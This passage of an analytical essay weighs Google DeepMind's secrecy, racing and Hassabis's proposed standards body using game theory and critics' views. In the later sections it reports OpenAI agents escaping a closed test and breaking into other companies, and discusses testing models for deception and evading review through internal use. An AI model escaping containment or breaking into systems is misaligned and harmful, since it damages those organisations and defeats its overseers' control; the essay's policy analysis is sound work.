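Secrecy may not slow competitors, either. Employees of leading laboratories told Albergotti that it makes little difference, because researchers change jobs so often that their companies might as well publish. Researchers who leave can't take the code with them, but they know which ideas worked. Google DeepMind's recent losses support the employees' account. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

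Universities get much less of this knowledge, and they employ many of the people who might criticise Google's work without wanting to sell a rival product. Secrecy can therefore hinder critics more than competitors. Hassabis could answer that a published paper reaches every developer at once, while a departing researcher helps only one company, usually one that was already among the leaders. Secrecy might then limit the number of serious competitors without slowing the leaders much.

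### How far does AlphaFold support Hassabis's case?

AlphaFold 2 shows that Hassabis's laboratory can do excellent science and let outsiders check it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could build AGI the same way, because predicting protein structures had three advantages that building general models lacks.

AlphaFold 2 has a narrow task, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, so biologists knew what kind of question to test it on. People use Gemini to write software, discuss an illness or plan a holiday. It may do one of these well and another badly, so good results on a hundred kinds of task don't guarantee good results on the next.

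CASP's assessors also had a right answer to check each prediction against. A laboratory could determine the protein's real shape, and the assessors could measure the prediction's error in ångströms. For a general model, experts often disagree about what a good answer would be, and about whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Parts of CASP would transfer quite well. An independent body could write new questions in secret and give them to every company's model on the same day. But it would have no correct answer to check against when judging whether a model will behave safely in a situation that has never arisen.

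AlphaFold's mistakes did little harm. A wrong shape may waste months of a biologist's work, but the confidence estimates give some warning, and later experiments usually reveal the error. When AlphaFold 3 appeared, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe pointed out that a good structure doesn't lead directly to a drug. A compound still has to pass toxicity tests and survive in the body, which frustrates drug companies but gives them many chances to catch a mistake. But someone who asks a chatbot about chest pains at night may act on the answer at once, and an AI agent with access to a company's files can delete them before anyone has checked its reasoning.

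(Correct predictions could be more dangerous than wrong ones if somebody used them to design a toxin, and this is why the developers of AlphaFold 3 consulted biosecurity experts.)

These differences don't rule out Hassabis's plan to let narrow systems bring benefits while scientists built AGI slowly, but the slow work would need methods of checking that AlphaFold never required. Even the narrow work has lost some people. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors have left, according to Nolan's data, and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the laboratory had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. Some moved to Gemini, but others went to genomics, nuclear fusion, enzyme design or Isomorphic, where they may build the next AlphaFold.

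### Telling caution from commerce

A careful laboratory has good reasons to keep some of its work secret. A paper about a better way to train models helps reckless developers as much as responsible ones, and a laboratory that thinks the field is moving too fast would make things worse by publishing it. Google published the transformer and then had to race against a company that had built a product on it. Releasing weights is riskier still, because nobody can recall them once they are on the internet. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes and other laboratories from adopting safety methods.

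A company that keeps a secret for commercial reasons has an incentive to call it a safety measure, so we should look at who it is willing to show the secret to. If it fears attackers, it can still show the details in confidence to independent reviewers, as Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for safety claims. Nature's reviewers already work in confidence, but Dunbrack, who was one of them, still didn't get AlphaFold 3's code, which is hard to explain by a fear of attackers.

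It also matters which papers the company blocks. A study that finds Gemini worse than GPT-4 puts nobody in danger. Under a real safety rule, the company would block dangerous papers even if they made Google look good, and would quickly release work that helps rivals make their models safer, even if that narrowed Google's lead.

The fixed six-month embargo also fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. Instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous after six months, while a technical lead over competitors may well be gone by then. Security flaws are an exception, since a short delay gives the developer time to fix them before attackers can read about them. This could have justified delaying the paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses, but not blocking it permanently.

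Google could publish each year how many papers it delayed or refused to release, the general reason for each decision, and whether safety staff or product managers made it. This could remove much of the doubt without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor.

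## Does competition justify giving up the careful plan?

Hassabis's main defence is that he had no real choice. He calls himself a "pragmatic engineer" as well as a scientist, and he thinks a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind without stopping the race. If he is right, it would be unfair to blame Google DeepMind for dropping a plan that nobody could have carried out. But every company in the race can make the same defence, so it needs checking.

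In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis described the competition as "pretty life or death" for the companies and said the United States and China were also in a race. He called the situation a "prisoners' dilemma" because making a model safer takes longer than "just putting it out there", so a company that skips the work gets an advantage.

### Two companies and two tables

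In a prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each be careful or rush. In each cell below, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does. The numbers are made up, and their ranking matters most.

| Prisoners' dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
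| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. So A rushes whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because A would rush even if it knew B would be careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help either, unless someone can punish the company that breaks it.

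Now suppose that winning by rushing is worth less, because a rushed system might do damage that its maker can't escape either.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B rushes, A should still rush, since 2 is better than 1. But if B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and only 3 by rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Two companies that both prefer to be careful may still race for years because each expects the other to rush. They will stop if they promise each other to be careful and each believes the other's promise.

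We can work out how much A must trust B for being careful to be the better choice. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt, A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from rushing, so being careful is better when p is above one half. In the prisoners' dilemma, A can expect 1 + 2p from being careful and 2 + 2p from rushing, so rushing is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

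Even in the stag hunt, cooperation gets harder with more companies. Suppose one company rushing is enough to spoil the arrangement, and A has four rivals who each have an 80% chance of keeping their word. If they decide independently, all four keep it only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so A should rush even though it trusts each of them fairly well. To justify staying careful, A would need some way to check on them.

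Real companies also compete repeatedly, which can make care worthwhile even in a prisoners' dilemma. If A rushes once and B then rushes in every later round, A gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point each round after that. A should therefore expect to lose more than it gains if the chance of another round is always above one half. This incentive to take care is weakest near AGI, when Hassabis wants the most care, because a company may think the next round will be the last one that matters.

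### Which game is Hassabis playing?

Hassabis's remarks at Stanford about the defector's advantage describe a prisoners' dilemma. But in the same answer he said that the heads of the laboratories discuss safety with one another and "nobody wants something catastrophic to go wrong", which sounds more like a stag hunt.

Hassabis gave another clue at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* This fits the stag hunt, in which a company wants to be careful if the others are. But a company in a prisoners' dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everybody, because it prefers everyone pausing (3) to everyone racing (2). To tell the games apart, Chang would have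 had to ask whether Google would stick to the pause if the others had stopped and nobody was checking.

Hassabis's views on the danger are better evidence. In a conversation with Amodei the same week, which the World Economic Forum published, he called the technical risk "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but said it would be much harder to solve if separate projects were racing each other. Someone who believes this should prefer a careful tie to a rushed victory. So his own preferences seem to fit the stag hunt, while "prisoners' dilemma" describes how he expects at least some of his competitors to behave. If even one rival prefers a rushed victory, it will rush whatever the others do, and their best reply is to rush as well.

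If most of the leaders feel as he does, though, a specific public offer could have helped. For example, Google could have offered to hold its next model back for three months if OpenAI and Anthropic did the same. Pichai would have had to agree, but Hassabis never publicly proposed anything like it in his three years as chief executive of the merged laboratory. At Davos he said a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, a condition that was almost impossible to meet. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, trusted Hassabis more than Altman or Amodei, but he pointed out that this was easy to say when nobody expected the others to agree.

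Hassabis had already turned down one request for a pause, an open letter from March 2023 in which Bengio and many others asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. He told Mallaby, his biographer, that he refused because only the signatories would have stopped and nobody could have monitored the pause. He also told Mallaby that chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by the end a gifted programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre, and the race would be worse than before.

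This is a good argument against a simple pause, but it is awkward for Hassabis, who has since said he would have liked AGI to arrive ten or twenty years later. His ideal laboratory, modelled on CERN, could keep working through those years and perhaps stay ahead of outsiders. But they would still get better chips every year, and he has not explained who would stop them from building AGI first.

### Can one company slow down alone?

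His defence depends heavily on the payoff of 1 that a careful company gets in the tables when its rival rushes. If we change that payoff to 2.5 in the stag hunt, being careful becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. So it matters how much a company actually loses by slowing down alone.

Many people in the industry think a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose a great deal. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, some anonymous,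 including 191 from Google, 330 from OpenAI and 533 from Anthropic. Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, signed.

The signatories wanted a pause to be possible later, but they were not asking anyone to stop yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

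Others replied that a company can slow down on its own. Zuckerberg argued in September that any company could do so when necessary, without waiting for the whole industry to agree (Blizovsky, 2026, *Should We Slow Down the AI Race?*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies being regulated (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Zuckerberg runs a competitor that would benefit if the others slowed down, but this doesn't make him wrong.

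Recent events give him some support. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two other companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. Two of the fastest companies in the race were able to interrupt training without a treaty, although interruptions after an accident are much easier to justify to investors than years of patient study.

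Google could probably slow down more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it has an enormous income from search advertising, whereas they depend on investors who expect rapid growth. When Google's flagship model was months late in 2026, its share price fell and some of its researchers left for rivals, but the Gemini app kept gaining users. The delay did real harm, but "life or death" describes a start-up's position better than Google's.

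The tables also allow only two choices, while a real company can be careful in many ways, some of which take very little effort. Competition may be a good reason not to wait ten years for AGI, but it is a poor reason to publish a model card three weeks after the model, or not to say how long outside testers had access to it.

China is the harder problem, because no American regulator can inspect a Chinese laboratory. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, had suggested to him at Davos that he could "just slow down", he had given much the same reason why he couldn't. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he added, the race would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

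Under Amodei's rule, a six-month lead would be too short to allow a ten-year delay unless China joined in. The American companies could still spend several more months studying their models, if they could agree among themselves. So the race with China can explain why Hassabis gave up on the long delay, but not why Google released its last two Flash models of the summer three weeks apart.

An agreement that included China would be very hard to reach. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it might be even harder than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Those treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

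### Does a careful laboratory have to stay in front?

Another argument for staying in the race is that only a leading laboratory can influence how it goes. Hassabis said at Stanford that he had spent years "planning and building influence", though he added that Google DeepMind was only one of several actors.

A good version of this argument is that only a company that could rush can offer to hold back in return for others doing the same. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and by the end of the day Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all supported him. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through. His support mattered because Google had frontier models it could hold back.

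But Google was not leading then. Its best available model ranked tenth on one index that month, yet Berkowitz still counted it among the four biggest laboratories whose agreement was newsworthy. A company evidently needs to be strong enough to matter, but that requires much less speed than trying to win.

Inside Google, Hassabis seems to have been persuasive when caution or generosity required the company to give up fairly little, and much less so when a large customer wanted something else. Google's executives readily agreed to give away AlphaFold's predicted structures, and he doubted that every company would have done so. In 2023 Google held back its largest Gemini model for two months to finish safety checks. But Perrigo noted that Hassabis's original condition about military use was gone within about ten years of the sale.

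He has probably had more effect on public debate. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told Mallaby that he would have liked another sentence about the benefits, but signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. Politicians find it harder to dismiss a danger as science fiction when the people building the technology say it worries them. However, Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed, had just left Google to speak more freely and had no trouble getting attention.

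A more serious problem is that every laboratory can claim to be the careful one that has to stay in front. Musk helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AGI, and Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company. Each new laboratory gave the others another competitor to keep up with, and the race can become very dangerous even if everyone in it sincerely believes they are the safest one to win.

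Google's own releases have also sped up the race and added to the pressure that Hassabis gives as a reason for Google's pace. The success of Gemini 3 in November 2025 led to the code red at OpenAI. OpenAI had other competitors and was already moving quickly, so its next model may have come out only a few weeks earlier than it otherwise would have.

At Davos two months later, he was proud of the speed. He said he had worked to bring "the kind of startup mentality" back to the organisation, and that it was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly". Later in the same conversation he said a slightly slower pace might be good for society, "but that would require some coordination". In an interview that Fortune (2026) published in April, he described a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" was much more important than the commercial race, but Google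 had not slowed down.

Hassabis has also suggested that competition could make AI safer. Business customers were demanding stronger guarantees about security and sensitive data, and in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) he called this pressure a possible "training run" for handling much greater risks. Competition probably does reduce risks to the customer. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the people the weapon might harm are not the bank's customers.

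### The standards body

If companies can't trust each other to be careful, they need somebody to check on them and punish the ones that cheat. Hassabis proposed roughly this in his July 2026 essay, when he was still chief executive.

He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models, supervised by the federal government. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding, which would have to be enough to hire excellent researchers and run tests on a very large scale. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

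The body would choose and update a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. At first, developers would submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards.

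At first the companies would help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers couldn't train their models to pass. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every three months to begin with. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

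The proposal suits both games. In a stag hunt, voluntary reviews might be enough, because each company would see that the others were submitting their models. If some companies would cheat even when the others were careful, the government would need the later, compulsory version, which would threaten cheaters with losing a very large market. That threat would also give Chinese developers who wanted American customers a reason to take part, though it couldn't stop them from building a model for use at home.

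News reports made the plan sound a little stronger than it was. Semafor described it as a call for oversight and potentially "a mandated pause", but Hassabis wrote of coordinating a slowdown and did not say that laboratories would have to comply. Amodei had gone further in June, calling for compulsory tests for risks including loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Hassabis preferred to start with a voluntary system and find out whether the tests worked. This is a reasonable way to develop a test, but it lets the least careful company stay out during the trial.

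### What the critics said

Other people who work on AI policy received the proposal fairly warmly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test AI systems. Wildeford thought it was better than nothing, but he did not consider FINRA a great model. He saw a higher risk of regulatory capture and thought such a body could not replace full government action.

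Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner, objected to the whole approach. He wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence and "not give industry regulatory power". His worry about industry power is fair, since the companies would pay for the body and help to write its first tests. Hassabis proposed some protection against this, including federal supervision, independent experts on the board and eventually secret tests. Without industry money, the body might also struggle to afford researchers whom Google would like to hire. But in its early years it would depend on the companies it regulates for both money and expertise.

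Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, was disappointed that the body would find out whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". That is a little unfair to the later version of the proposal, under which a developer could not release a model in the United States if it failed the tests. But the essay does not cover what the developer would have to do with that model, or whether it could immediately start training a larger one. It also does not specify what test result would trigger a slowdown or make clear who would decide on one.

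Soares also complained that Hassabis wrote that experts disagree without saying by how much. According to Soares, some put the chance of total catastrophe at around 5% and others at 50% or more. Even a 5% risk would be intolerable in any other industry, and a voluntary review looks like a modest response to either estimate.

Eli Tyre raised a more specific gap, asking whether a company could escape review by never releasing its most powerful model and using it only internally to develop stronger ones. Under Hassabis's proposal as written, it apparently could, because the review is tied to release. OpenAI gave an example that same month. Nolan reported that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended for the public. A body that waited for companies to announce a release would not have reviewed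 it.

This may be the most damaging objection, but it is one of the easiest to address. The body could require a review before a company gives a new model broad access to its computers or lets it do a large share of the company's AI research. Companies would probably resist, because outsiders would see their best work months before customers did.

Aaron Scher raised the same concern about internal use, and also doubted that the proposed body could start, verify and enforce a slowdown. He called the proposal "far too little too late" and wanted a long-term international treaty to halt the creation of superintelligence. He is right that a testing organisation has few ways to make companies stop training. Enforcing a slowdown would require knowing where the large clusters of chips are and what they are used for, which is a different job from examining a finished model. But no such treaty exists,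 and negotiators would need people who know how to test models and inspect laboratories. The body Hassabis proposed could train some of them, as long as governments didn't treat it as a substitute for the treaty.

Others thought he was asking for too much. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, thought existing laws and incentives were enough, as they are for other software.

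### Should careful people leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, doubts that regulation will arrive in time. In October 2026 he published an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He named Hassabis, Altman and Amodei among the leaders who have often spoken about the risk but "have not done enough to address it".

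Bengio said he had wrongly played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He now saw a similar danger in the arguments that an American company has to win because China would be worse, or that one American company has to win because only it would behave morally. He rejected both because he thought no country or company was prepared to build AI safely.

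This is a strong reply to someone who thinks their own side can safely win, but it doesn't show that the race slows down when a careful person leaves. Bengio granted that employees had real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. Google also needs people to test Gemini, and if its most careful researchers left, less careful ones might take over the testing. Bengio was openly recruiting as well as warning. He wanted the people who left to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

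The post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* makes a harsher case for leaving. It warns that methods for controlling a model can also help a company turn it into a product, that a reputation for safety helps labs recruit idealistic people who then make the models more capable, and that managers can give researchers work they never signed up for. It cites DeepMind's merger with Google Brain as one example of companies shifting under competitive pressure.

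Whether a safety researcher should stay at Google DeepMind depends largely on what her work changes. If she builds a monitor that lets Google release a model it would otherwise have kept back, Bengio's worry applies, although the monitor may also protect people. If she designs a test that makes Google delay a dangerous model, she may do more good by staying. She could reasonably ask how often the company has postponed a release because of work like hers. The clearest public example, the two months Google spent on Gemini Ultra, is nearly three years old.

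Staff may also have more influence if they decide in advance what would make them leave. Before Turner resigned over the Pentagon contract, more than 250 Google DeepMind employees had signed a petition he organised asking Jeff Dean to fight for limits on military use. Google signed the contract anyway. A company can easily ignore a petition if it expects nearly everyone who signed to stay. It would have to take 250 people more seriously if they had credibly promised to resign together. That would be a smaller version of the promise the laboratories have failed to make to each other.

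Hassabis, Legg and Kavukcuoglu do not appear to have answered Bengio in public. Six days after Bengio's letter, The Irish Times reported Hassabis's remarks about balancing regulation with opportunity, which were milder than his support for Amodei a month earlier. Google has joined the White House's voluntary accord, but none of the three has publicly proposed a specific delay or a test result that would make the company slow down.
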